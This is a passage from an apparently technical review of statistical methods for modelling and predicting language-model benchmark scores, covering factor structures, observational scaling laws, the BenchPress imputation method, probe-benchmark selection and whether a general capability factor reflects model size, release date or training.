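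The axes rest on little data, since only 6% of the cells have a score and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The developers then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, but the runs still produced different axes. They produced a single set only after the developers added a second assumption, which nudges each new release in a model family above the previous one. That assumption is reasonable on average, but it makes the index slower to show that a release got worse at something.

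Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs place the human tiers differently from the other six, by an average of 2.7 units on the agentic axis. The two solutions fit the scores equally well. In six runs, the best models have probably overtaken average people on the fluid axis, and in the other four they have not. The same data therefore support two different estimates of when models will pass a given human level.

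The "Legacy QA" axis could partly reflect which models took which tests, and it may not describe an ability at all. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results from models released after mid-2024. People score higher than current models on this axis, but no current model has taken those eight tests.

### Six structures for individual answers

All of these statistical models use one average score per benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make it count twice, even though no language model had answered any new questions. Averages also don't show whether the questions within a benchmark measure the same thing.

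*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses individual answers instead. Its data come from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard and cover 4,287 submitted models and about 88 million answers. The leaderboard has six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA, BBH (a mixture of hard reasoning tasks), MATH Level 5 (competition-style mathematics), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit).

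Fitting over 20,000 questions at once was not feasible, so Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew small random samples of questions from each benchmark and fitted six candidate structures to every sample. The table below gives two measures of fit, the CFI (here applied to correlations between questions) and the AUC, which is computed on data held out of the fit. The AUC is the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

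| Structure | Assumption | CFI | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | one ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | a single ability behind every answer | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | a general factor that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | one ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | a general factor plus an unrelated ability per benchmark | 0.84 | 0.95 |
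| Correlated bifactor | a general factor plus benchmark abilities that can correlate | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model. For model i and question j from benchmark k, it is

P(correct) = σ(a_j0 g_i + a_jk s_ik − b_j)

Here g_i is model i's general ability and s_ik is its specific ability on benchmark k. The slopes a_j0 and a_jk determine how much question j depends on each. Since g and the specific abilities are uncorrelated, s_ik describes what the questions in benchmark k have in common beyond the general factor.

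The independent-factors model predicts held-out answers equally well, but it cannot explain why benchmarks correlate. The correlated bifactor model reproduces the correlations best but predicts held-out answers much worse, which suggests that it fits noise. The bifactor model does well on both measures, though its CFI is still below the usual standard of 0.95.

The low AUC of the two structures with correlated abilities is somewhat suspect. The hierarchical model is a restricted version of the correlated-factors model and has the same CFI, yet its AUC is 0.21 higher. Unstable estimation may explain such a large gap better than a wrong assumption about abilities does. The table therefore gives strong evidence for a general factor but weaker evidence that the specific abilities are unrelated. In human data, bifactor models tend to overstate the general factor, and nobody has yet established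 whether they also do so for language models.

Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions between benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The bifactor model's CFI dropped only from 0.84 to 0.80, compared with 0.76 for a general factor alone. So nearly half of the improvement from adding specific factors remains when questions are grouped at random, and the rest depends on grouping them by their actual benchmark.

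### Model size, tuning and the top of the leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues then related each ability to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A tenfold increase in parameters goes with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor. The reliability of this slope is 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the slope hardly changes from one sample of questions to another. The specific factor for MMLU-Pro also rises, by 0.52 units, but the reliability of that slope is only 0.57. Larger models may therefore do even better on knowledge questions than their general ability would suggest.

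By contrast, the instruction-following factor (IFEval) has almost no relationship with model size (−0.08), but it is 1.82 units higher for models with a chat template, the conversation format a model learns during instruction tuning. That estimate has a reliability of 0.99. The coefficient probably combines the effects of tuning and of asking questions in a familiar format. Models with a template also score 1.03 units lower on the MuSR factor, though this estimate is less stable. These are correlations in a public collection of models with incomplete documentation, so they don't prove that tuning improves one skill at the expense of another.

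Only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% by leaderboard average is also in the top 1% when models are ranked by the general factor. The two rankings still correlate at 0.86, and about 90% of models remain within the top tenth. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stay there.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions depend heavily on noise. Noise is one reason for the turnover, since a model needs some luck to lead thousands of others. But the leaderboard average also rewards instruction following and mathematics, and the general factor leaves out whatever is specific to those tests. A model that fell out of the top 1% may have been lucky or unusually good at following instructions. The estimates of the general factor also take size and type of tuning into account, which pulls a small model with excellent answers towards the average for its size.

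### Subjects within a single exam

The six benchmarks differ in format and scoring as well as subject. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids this problem by studying a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU. It analyses the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects.

Xie and colleagues estimate a separate ability for every subject and pull these estimates towards a common general ability. Without the pull, each subject's ability is estimated separately, and the estimates are unreliable for small subjects with about 100 questions. An unlimited pull would give all subjects the same ability. They used cross-validation to choose a strength between these extremes.

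They measure how far a subject lies from the general direction by the sine of the angle between subject ability and general ability, which equals √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two across models. The squared sine is the share of variance in subject ability that general ability does not explain. The median sine is 0.106, so that share is about 1% for a typical subject.

A few subjects are much further away. College mathematics has a sine of 0.749, which leaves 56% of the variance unexplained, and its ranking of models correlates at only 0.44 with the general ranking. For "global facts" and "moral scenarios", the unexplained share is about a third, and for abstract algebra, it is 29%.

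The other subjects appear close partly because the method's pull can move a subject almost exactly onto the general direction. In the raw scores, the median correlation between subjects is 0.92, which is high but leaves more room for differences. Subjects that depart from the general direction are more informative because they do so despite the pull. College mathematics, high school mathematics and the two main physics exams also separate from the other subjects along the same dimension. Several tests that depart together are better evidence of a separate quantitative ability than one unusual exam would be.

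Ignoring these departures greatly changes the rankings of some models. When Xie and colleagues forced all subjects to share one ability, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank went from 234 to 1,399.

The sample is less diverse than its size suggests. About 98% of the models are community variants, many of them built on the same few base models. If one base model was good at mathematics, hundreds of its variants could share that strength. The leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues used has the same weakness.

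### Real abilities and artefacts

Answers to individual questions help separate measurement error from real skill in a benchmark's specific variance. A lucky guess on one question does not make the next answer more likely to be right, so if answers within a benchmark are still correlated after the general factor is removed, something systematic must connect them.

For IFEval and MATH, much of the specific variance is systematic. Hardy and colleagues estimate the reliability of their specific factors at 0.68 and 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the general factor. The specific factors for the other four benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.25 to 0.29, so most of the variation in their estimates is noise. But these figures come from small samples of questions. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, ten times as many questions of the same quality would raise a reliability of 0.29 to about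 0.80. A specific factor with low reliability here could therefore still be a real ability that a full benchmark would measure well.

Systematic variation can also come from influences other than ability. For example, models that ignore the required answer format will lose marks on every question that checks it, however well they understand the subject, and this alone will make those questions correlate. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions that remained correlated after accounting for the abilities in each of the six structures, which points to other shared influences. The random regrouping suggests that some of these influences affect questions from more than one benchmark.

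Faulty questions are another source. In the analysis by Xie and colleagues, 2,589 of the MMLU questions, or 19.6%, have an estimated slope of zero. Models answer them correctly only 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and models with more general ability do slightly worse on them. Some of these questions may contain traps, but wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern. Many of the questions are in virology, college chemistry and abstract algebra.

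Leaked answers could also be mistaken for a special talent, because a model that had memorised the answer key would get even the faulty questions "right". Seventeen of the 20 highest-ranked models in the study belong to one series of fine-tuned models whose results Hugging Face users had already questioned. When the analysis assumes a single ability across all subjects, the models in this series drop to ranks between 33 and 854. However, Qwen2-72B, a base model from Alibaba, also drops from 17th to 734th, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain all of the changes in rank.

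## Predicting a model's results from a few measurements

If a few factors describe what a model can do, a handful of its scores should be enough to predict the others. This is a harder test than fitting factors to a complete table of scores, because the predictions can be wrong. It is also useful for monitoring, where people would want to run a few benchmarks on a new model and estimate the rest.

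### Observational scaling laws

Developers often predict a larger model's performance from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's errors to the computation used to train it. To fit one, they train several models of different sizes with the same recipe. Few outside researchers can afford this, and most public model families come in only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted scaling laws to models that other people had already trained.

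The difficulty is that some families get much more ability out of the same amount of computation than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore put a short list of capabilities between computation and results. For model m from family f, they assume that

B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

logit(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

Here S_m is the list of the model's capabilities, usually three numbers, and a dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The top line is the factor model x = Lf + e without the remainder e, so the model's result B_im on standard benchmark i is a weighted sum of its capabilities. In the middle line, each capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation C_m, with a slope θ_f and a starting level ν_f specific to the model's family. In the bottom line, E_m is the model's error rate on another task, and logit(E) is log(E/(1 − E)). The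 weights β and the constant α are the same for every family.

Substituting the middle line into the bottom one gives

logit(E_m) ≈ (β · θ_f) log C_m + (β · ν_f + α)

which is an ordinary scaling law for a single family. Predictions don't need the middle line, however. The standard benchmarks give S_m, and S_m gives the expected error on the new task. The method therefore works for models such as GPT-4, whose training computation is secret. But it predicts test results from other test results, so it can't say what a model will do before anyone has trained and tested it.

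The main dataset covers 77 models from 21 families. All are base models, trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. The eight standard benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first principal component explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explain about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of computation (R² above 0.9).

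Ruan and colleagues did not standardise the scores before this analysis, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores count for more. The models' scores span 62 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 29 on TruthfulQA. The 97% is therefore not directly comparable with percentages from standardised tables, where every benchmark has equal weight.

### Tests on stronger and later models

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2 7B, then used it to predict the results of the other 30. They began with tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because performance seemed to jump from chance to a high level as models grew. These included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. With dozens of models plotted, the scores followed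 steep but smooth S-curves. Predictions of the stronger models' results were much more accurate when based on the three capabilities than on training computation, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance.

The fitted formulas also show that a small component can matter a great deal for one task. For three-digit subtraction, the log-odds of a correct answer are

5.98 PC1 + 8.74 PC2 + 39.55 PC3 − 4.68

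where PC1 to PC3 are the three components. The second and third components together explain about 17% of the variance in the full table, so the third explains at most half of that. But its weight here is so large that it would affect the prediction more than the first component does if it explained as little as 2%. An analyst who dropped it as negligible would lose much of the information about subtraction. The weights are not a list of the skills the task requires, though. Rewritten in terms of the original benchmarks, the formula gives its largest weight to XWinograd, a multilingual test that involves no arithmetic.

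Ruan and colleagues next predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model takes many actions in a row. They held out the best 10% of models on each, including GPT-4, and the predictions came close. But the dataset has only 27 instruction-tuned models, so each of these tests held out at most three. When they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the formula somewhat underestimated the held-out scores, which is the more dangerous kind of error for monitoring capabilities.

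Programming has the largest weight in both formulas. If a model scored 10 points higher on the programming test HumanEval and its other scores stayed the same, a predicted AgentBench score of 30% would rise to about 36%.

The same approach predicted how much two prompting methods help. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Self-consistency adds a vote among several such answers. Formulas fitted to weaker models predicted stronger models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without these methods. They also correctly predicted that the gain from chain-of-thought prompting would grow faster with capability than the extra gain from voting.

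Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the four "emergent" tasks matched the results well. The paper describes the predictions for GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting as "a bit off", but they followed the trend and were still better than predictions based on compute. This is the most convincing test in the paper because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the new models. But the new models were conventional base models released within four months, so the test provides little evidence about how well the formulas would work if training methods changed.

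In a separate test on harder benchmarks, the method gave reasonable forecasts for graduate-level science, competition mathematics and a mixture of reasoning tasks. Ruan and colleagues fitted new formulas for these benchmarks, so the forecasts were not preregistered. They also left out two benchmarks on which no existing open model did meaningfully better than chance. Forecasts would be most useful for monitoring in such cases, before any model has the ability. Among the "emergent" tasks, the method did worst on transliterating words into phonetic symbols. It predicted that scores would improve but not how they would improve, possibly because none of the eight standard benchmarks covers the skill.

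In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extended the method to forecast future scores. They predicted a general capability rating from a model's release date, then an agent benchmark score from that rating. For the start of 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified for agents with simple, general-purpose software around the model and 87% for the best agents. The forecasts differ because an agent's score also depends on the software and effort used to get the most out of the model, which a list of the model's own capabilities leaves out.

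### How BenchPress fills in missing scores

The method of Ruan and colleagues needs a fixed set of benchmarks that nearly every model has taken, which public score tables rarely contain. BenchPress, a program by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, predicts any missing score from whatever scores a model has. Their main table, the 84-by-133 score matrix described earlier, dates from May 2026 and contains 2,604 scores, mostly from developers' own publications.

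BenchPress first converts every percentage s to log(s/(100 − s)) and standardises each benchmark. On this scale, it predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

x_mb ≈ a_m + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2

The offset a_m is the model's average standardised score on the benchmarks it was tested on. The two u values describe how the model departs from this average, and the two v values describe how strongly each departure affects the benchmark. The full formula also has an overall mean and a mean for each benchmark, but standardisation sets both to zero.

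The program finds the u and v values that minimise the squared prediction errors on the known scores, plus a penalty on large values. The penalty keeps the corrections small for models and benchmarks with little data. The program starts with random v values and holds them fixed while it finds each model's two u values by an ordinary regression on that model's known scores. It then fixes the u values, solves for the v values in the same way, and keeps alternating, a method called alternating least squares. BenchPress repeats this from ten random starting points, averages the results and converts them back to percentages.

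Suppose a benchmark has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, and a model has an offset of 0.8. Without the correction, the predicted score is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, or 77%. If the model's u values are 0.5 and −0.3 and the benchmark's v values are 0.6 and 0.4, the correction is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, which raises the prediction to 1.38, or 80%.

The offset can mislead when models have been tested on different benchmarks. Developers run the newest and hardest benchmarks mostly on strong models, so a strong model may be only average among the models tested. If it has results only on such benchmarks, its offset will be close to zero, and the corrections have to account for its strength.

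### What the effective rank of two means

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the effective rank of two with a simpler method, Soft-Impute. It fills in the missing scores with estimates, finds the best approximation with a given number of factors, replaces the estimates with values from that approximation, and repeats. Two factors were best with or without the log conversion.

Near-copies of a model in the table could have caused this result, so they repeated the test on the newest 17 models, predicting each from older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Two factors were again best on the log scale. On the original percentage scale, one, two and three factors did about equally well.

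The effective rank, or the number of factors that predicts best, depends on the prediction method as well as on the table. Of the other methods that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried, one that allows only non-negative factors did best with one factor, while probabilistic matrix factorisation did best with three or five. Both were less accurate than BenchPress, which uses three numbers per model, the model's average and two corrections to it.

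As further evidence, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took parts of the table with no missing scores and found that two components explained between 91% and 98% of the variance in each. However, these complete tables are small, ranging from 42 models with four benchmarks to six models with 13, so they leave little room for further factors to appear. Two components would explain at least half the variance in any table with four benchmarks. They would explain at least 40% in any table with six models, because six models can differ in at most five independent ways.

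### Accuracy on hidden scores

To measure accuracy, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. They compared 84 combinations of score conversions and prediction methods. The version they adopted, BenchPress, has a median error of 4.6 points, about half the roughly 10-point median error from predicting each benchmark's average.

The advantage varies between tables:

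| Score table | Models × benchmarks | Median error of BenchPress | Median error of a simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main table, May 2026 | 84 × 133 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| HELM | 83 × 207 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Every Eval Ever, a public collection of evaluation results | 653 × 498 | 2.9 | 7.0 |

The simple guess is the benchmark's average in the main table and the benchmark's median in the other two tables. On HELM, BenchPress is only about 30% better than the simple guess, even though its error in points is lower than in the main table. On an August 2026 update of the main table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.4 points.

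Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave GPT-5.5 the known scores of a model and its five most similar peers, and asked it to guess the hidden score. Its median error was 4.7 points with names removed, almost the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 points with the real names visible. GPT-5.5 may have remembered some published scores, or it may also have used other knowledge about the models and benchmarks that wasn't in the table.

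Zeng and Papailiopoulos also adapted the method of Ruan and colleagues to the same table. Its median error was 5.9 points when it used the eight benchmarks with the most scores. Even those eight columns had gaps, so this was not a fair test of the method's original purpose. They consider it better suited than BenchPress to predicting a strong model's scores from weaker models alone.

BenchPress's predicted scores put two models in the right order 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their true scores on the benchmark differ by at least five points. BenchPress is less reliable at identifying the leaders. On a typical benchmark, the predicted top 10% contains only 72% of the models that are really in the top 10%, even though many of the scores in the ranking are known rather than predicted. Someone monitoring cybersecurity capabilities, for example, could miss some of the strongest models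 by testing only the predicted leaders.

### Choosing five benchmarks

Some combinations of tests are more informative than others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built probe sets one benchmark at a time, always adding the one that most reduced the median prediction error across the table. The best set of five was GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points. When they allowed only cheap benchmarks, the set was GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the coding test Aider Polyglot and two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, and the median error rose to 4.55 points.

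These figures somewhat overstate how accurate the predictions are, because they include the scores on the five chosen benchmarks, which count as predictions with zero error. If all 84 models had scores on all five, these would make up 420 of the 2,604 scores, or 16%. The median error on the remaining scores would then be about 5 points instead of 3.93, assuming the errors follow a normal or exponential distribution.

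Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the same table to choose the probes and to measure their accuracy. They searched all 142,506 sets of five from the 30 most promising benchmarks and found none better than the one they chose. This shows only that their choice is the best of those sets for the May 2026 table. They describe the result as a reconstruction of existing scores and advise repeating the selection for any other table.

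The choice of probes also depends on what they are meant to predict. Most published scores are in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and knowledge, so a set of probes that minimises the overall median error will mainly suit those subjects. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead searched for the benchmarks that best preserved the ranking of models, they found GPQA Diamond, a web-search test, Codeforces, a reading test and a test of finding items on a computer screen. Someone monitoring capabilities in biology or cyberattacks could use the same procedure but would have to measure the probes' success on those subjects.

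Some probe sets contain several similar mathematics contests. The additional contests provide little information about other abilities, but they help because averaging noisy measurements of the same ability gives a more reliable estimate.

### Newly released models

Predicting hidden scores for a model already in the table is easier than predicting scores for a new model, because the new model did not influence the fit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore predicted scores for 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, fitting each prediction only to models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points when they used one randomly chosen score from the new model, 4.83 with five scores, and 2.57 with ten.

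The revealed scores again count as zero error, which can greatly lower the median error of a model with few published scores. Grok 3 has only 21 scores in the table, so revealing ten makes nearly half of its predictions correct by definition, and its median error is 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79, so revealing ten has little direct effect on its median error, which is 5.7 points.

The same pattern appears across the 27 models. When ten scores are revealed, the ten models with fewer than 30 published scores have errors between 0.5 and 2.1 points. The ten models with at least 40 published scores have errors between 2.3 and 5.7 points, with a median of about 4.

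A typical model in this test has 34 published scores. If errors again follow a bell-shaped or exponential distribution, the reported medians correspond to errors of roughly 9.5, 6 and 5 points on the scores that BenchPress had to predict. Most of the improvement comes from the first few results from a new model. More measurements still help, but going from five to ten reduces the error much less than it does in the published figures.

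### Predicting without tests from the same category

If benchmark scores mostly reflect general capability, tests from other subjects should predict a mathematics score nearly as well as other mathematics tests do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked this on 43 benchmarks by hiding all the other benchmarks in the same category as the one being predicted. The predictions did not become significantly worse (p = 0.83 for percentage errors and 0.73 for errors in points). Zhu also predicted scores on professional and tool-using tests well from other benchmarks.

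By contrast, hiding the benchmarks that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more, whatever their category, clearly increased prediction errors. A mathematics test can predict a coding test well, and some tests with the same label have little in common.

This is good evidence that ordinary scores depend heavily on abilities shared across subjects, but weaker evidence that a monitor can ignore a subject. A test that finds no significant difference can miss a small one, and this test compared typical errors for each benchmark, which would barely change if one model in 20 were unusually good at a subject. The table also includes only subjects on which at least eight of its models have been tested.

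### Models and benchmarks that are hard to predict

The average error is a poor guide to the error for any particular model, because errors differ about 40-fold between models. For ten of the 84 models, the median prediction is off by more than 15% of the true score. The same is true of 14 of the 49 benchmarks examined individually. Percentages exaggerate errors on very hard tests, where predicting 5% for a true score of 4% counts as a 25% error, but the differences between models are too large for this to explain fully.

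A model's scores are easier to predict when the table contains another model with a very similar profile, when more of its own scores are known, and when the other models are recent. Scores are also easier to predict for reasoning models and high-scoring models. A benchmark's scores are easier to predict when many models have been tested on it, when the scores don't vary much, and when at least one other benchmark correlates strongly with it. BenchPress fails mainly for models with no similar model in the table and for benchmarks that don't correlate with others.

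Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 127 of 132 benchmarks correlate at 0.85 or more, positively or negatively, with at least one other. But they required only five models with scores on both benchmarks, and with so few, a search through dozens of unrelated benchmarks would usually find a correlation this strong by chance. They cite an office-work rating and a web-search test that correlate at 0.99 across five models, and warn against drawing conclusions from it.

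Of all the benchmarks, a suite of safety tests has the weakest correlation with its closest match. That match is HumanEval, and the correlation is 0.62, so HumanEval explains only about 38% of the variation in safety scores. The safety suite also has one of the five smallest loadings on the general factor. The typical error when predicting it from HumanEval is 5.8 points, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted and checked this prediction on the same models, so errors on new models would probably be larger. Other benchmarks without a close match include a test of finding details in long documents and HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

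The table includes the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, in which agents try to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. CyberGym has one of the most extreme loadings on the second factor, so general capability alone would predict its scores poorly. Web-search tests and mathematics contests from 2026 are at the same end of this factor, while coding and long-document tests are at the other.

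The second factor, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret as a difference between subjects, may partly reflect which models took which tests. The tests at CyberGym's end of the factor are also mostly newer, and few models have taken both the old and the new tests. The "Legacy QA" axis in Epoch AI's four-ability model may partly reflect the same thing. CyberGym's position on the second factor is therefore weak evidence about which other skills correlate with hacking ability.

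### Estimating the error of a prediction

A monitor deciding whether to skip a benchmark needs to know how far off the predicted score might be. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained small neural networks to estimate the size of each error before anyone runs the benchmark. The networks consider how much BenchPress and other good prediction methods disagree about the score, and how much evidence the table contains, such as the number of known scores and how similar the closest model and benchmark are to the ones being predicted.

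The networks' reliability estimates separate more accurate predictions from less accurate ones. The median error is 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions that the networks rate as most reliable and 3.1 points for the top 60%, compared with 4.6 for all predictions.

The error estimates can also be turned into prediction intervals. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided the actual error on each of the other hidden scores by its estimated error and took the value that 90% of these ratios stay below. Multiplying a new error estimate by this value gives the distance from the prediction to either end of its 90% interval. The intervals are about 27 points wide. A predicted score of 50% would have an interval from about 36% to 64%, and one true score in ten would still fall outside its interval.

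Predictions this accurate can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but they are often too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed a specific threshold. If a monitor wants to act when a model reaches 60% on some test, a prediction of 50% with an interval this wide doesn't rule out that the model has already reached 60%.

Scores on new benchmarks are even harder to predict. In a separate experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many models had a known score on the target benchmark. The 80% interval was 32 points wide with five models and 23 points wide with 20. A new test of a dangerous capability will usually have few results at first, so predictions for it will be least precise when the test is most needed.

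Ruan and colleagues found that 12 carefully chosen models, out of 47, were enough to fit their formulas for GSM8K nearly as well as the full set. The 12 included weak, strong and programming-focused models. Using randomly chosen models gave a much worse fit. Someone monitoring AI capabilities with a new test could therefore run it on a small, varied set of older models before trying to predict a new model's result.

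### Models stronger than any in the table

The newest and strongest models matter most for monitoring, but they are the least likely to have close peers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how well older models' results help predict newer ones. They sorted the 84 models by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third, using three known scores for each model. Predictions based on the middle third were more accurate than those based on the oldest third, so a table of results will become less useful for predicting new models' scores if nobody updates it.

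*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) had earlier found a similar limit. It predicted results on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, from details such as a model's size and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The predictions were accurate, with an R² above 0.9, for prompts with more examples than those in the predictor's training data, but extrapolating to larger models remained difficult. Adding even 10% of the larger models' results to that data made the predictions much more accurate.

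The same problem appears when researchers try to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small selection of its questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on the new model being similar to the models used for fitting. When the new model was stronger than those models, few methods did better than averaging its results on a random sample of questions.

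*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated this kind of test with the strongest 30% of models held out. Every method except AIPW did worse than the random sample. AIPW uses the new model's results on a random sample to correct the predictions, and its advantage over the random sample alone was within the margin of error.

These studies predict a model's score on a benchmark from its answers to some of that benchmark's questions, which should be easier than predicting it from other benchmarks. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about Ruan and colleagues' success in predicting the scores of stronger models, which for agent tasks was based on very few models. Testing a new model on a random sample of questions avoids the problem because it measures that model directly and doesn't assume that strong models behave like weaker ones.

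## What produces the general factor: size, release date and training

Predicting one benchmark score from others works only while the cause of their correlation persists. If that cause is a single ability inside the models, the correlation should extend to subjects that nobody has tested. But if scores rise together only because developers work on many skills at once, the correlation does not extend to skills that developers ignore.

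### One ability, many abilities or a mixed sample

Epoch AI describes both possibilities in the analysis that found the "Claudiness" component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do this work because customers want models that can do everything, so the scores still rise together. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

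A third explanation is that most tables mix old, weak models with new, strong ones. Any two skills that improved over the years will correlate in such a table, even if the skills are otherwise unrelated. Krakauer notes that this is a basic difference from human testing, because developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, whereas people are not successive versions of one another.

The explanations differ most in what they imply about a skill that nobody trains for. In the deep world, the skill rises with general capability, and a monitor can estimate it from other scores. In the contingent world, it stays low until a developer works on it, and it can then rise quickly while other scores hardly move. Under the third explanation, the skill may or may not improve over time, but a general score would be little help in predicting it among models of the same size and age.

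Epoch AI suggests testing this directly with a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. If its scores followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, so the well-known ones are a biased sample. The available evidence is less direct. Some studies adjust scores for size or date, and others change the training and measure the effect.

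### Adjusting for model size

Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice tasks that range from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. For each subtask, Kearns fitted the curve

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

where n is a model's number of parameters, c is the score from guessing, and α and β set the steepness and position of the curve. This is the S-curve of item response theory with the logarithm of size in place of ability. Kearns subtracted the fitted scores from the actual ones and correlated what was left. The mean rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

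A correlation of 0.48 is too high for parameter count to be the whole explanation. But the fall from 0.64 makes size look less important than it is, because removing size also removes part of the variance on which a correlation is based. Suppose that size explains the same share s of the variance in every subtask. What is left then has a variance of 1 − s and a covariance of 0.64 − s, which gives

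(0.64 − s) / (1 − s) = 0.48

and s is about 0.31. On this estimate, size produces nearly half of the original correlation of 0.64. The estimate is rough, since the curves explain anywhere from 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask.

Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. It doesn't reflect the amount or quality of the training text, which both vary widely between models of equal size. Some of the remaining correlation could therefore come from differences in training data.

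In a separate test, Kearns fitted three prediction methods to the lower 80% of scores on each subtask and used them to predict the top 20%. The method that used only model size was the least accurate on all 19 subtasks, with an average squared error of 3.56. The other two methods used scores on the other subtasks and had average errors of 1.16 and 1.47. Scores on other subtasks therefore contain information about the strongest models that their size does not.

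Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, partly because the largest factor accounts for 72% of the common variance in an ordinary factor analysis but only 41% in a model that includes size. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because the second model also uses log-odds instead of raw scores. A version with log-odds but without size also gives 41%, so the change of scale can explain the whole difference.

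### Adjusting for release date

Most developers of leading models don't publish parameter counts, so studies of these models adjust for release date instead. Krakauer used 19 models and fitted a straight-line trend over time to scores on each of five benchmarks. Release date explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, the lowest share, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, the highest. After Krakauer removed the trends, scores on all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated. The first principal component explained 77% of the remaining variance, compared with 90% of the variance before the trends were removed.

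The 77% is a share of the variance left after removing the trends, which accounted for around half of the original variance or more. Much of the general factor in this table reflects the difference between old and new models. But models that score well for their age on one of the five tests also tend to score well for their age on the others, which the difference between old and new models can't explain.

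Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. Its share fell from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived, but the 64% is based on only four models, so the fall is at most suggestive. The other two periods show no clear trend, with 79% for three models before March 2023 and 80% for seven models from mid-2024.

When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a single table, the first component's share fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%. This doesn't rule out that the general factor has weakened among new models, because the old, weak models stay in the table and would keep its correlations high even if the newest models had become specialized.

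Krakauer then removed the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialised abilities that the general factor conceals. However, removing the component would produce an average close to this with or without such abilities. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight on the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remaining scores must then sum to about zero, and five variables that sum to zero and have equal variances have an average correlation of −0.25.

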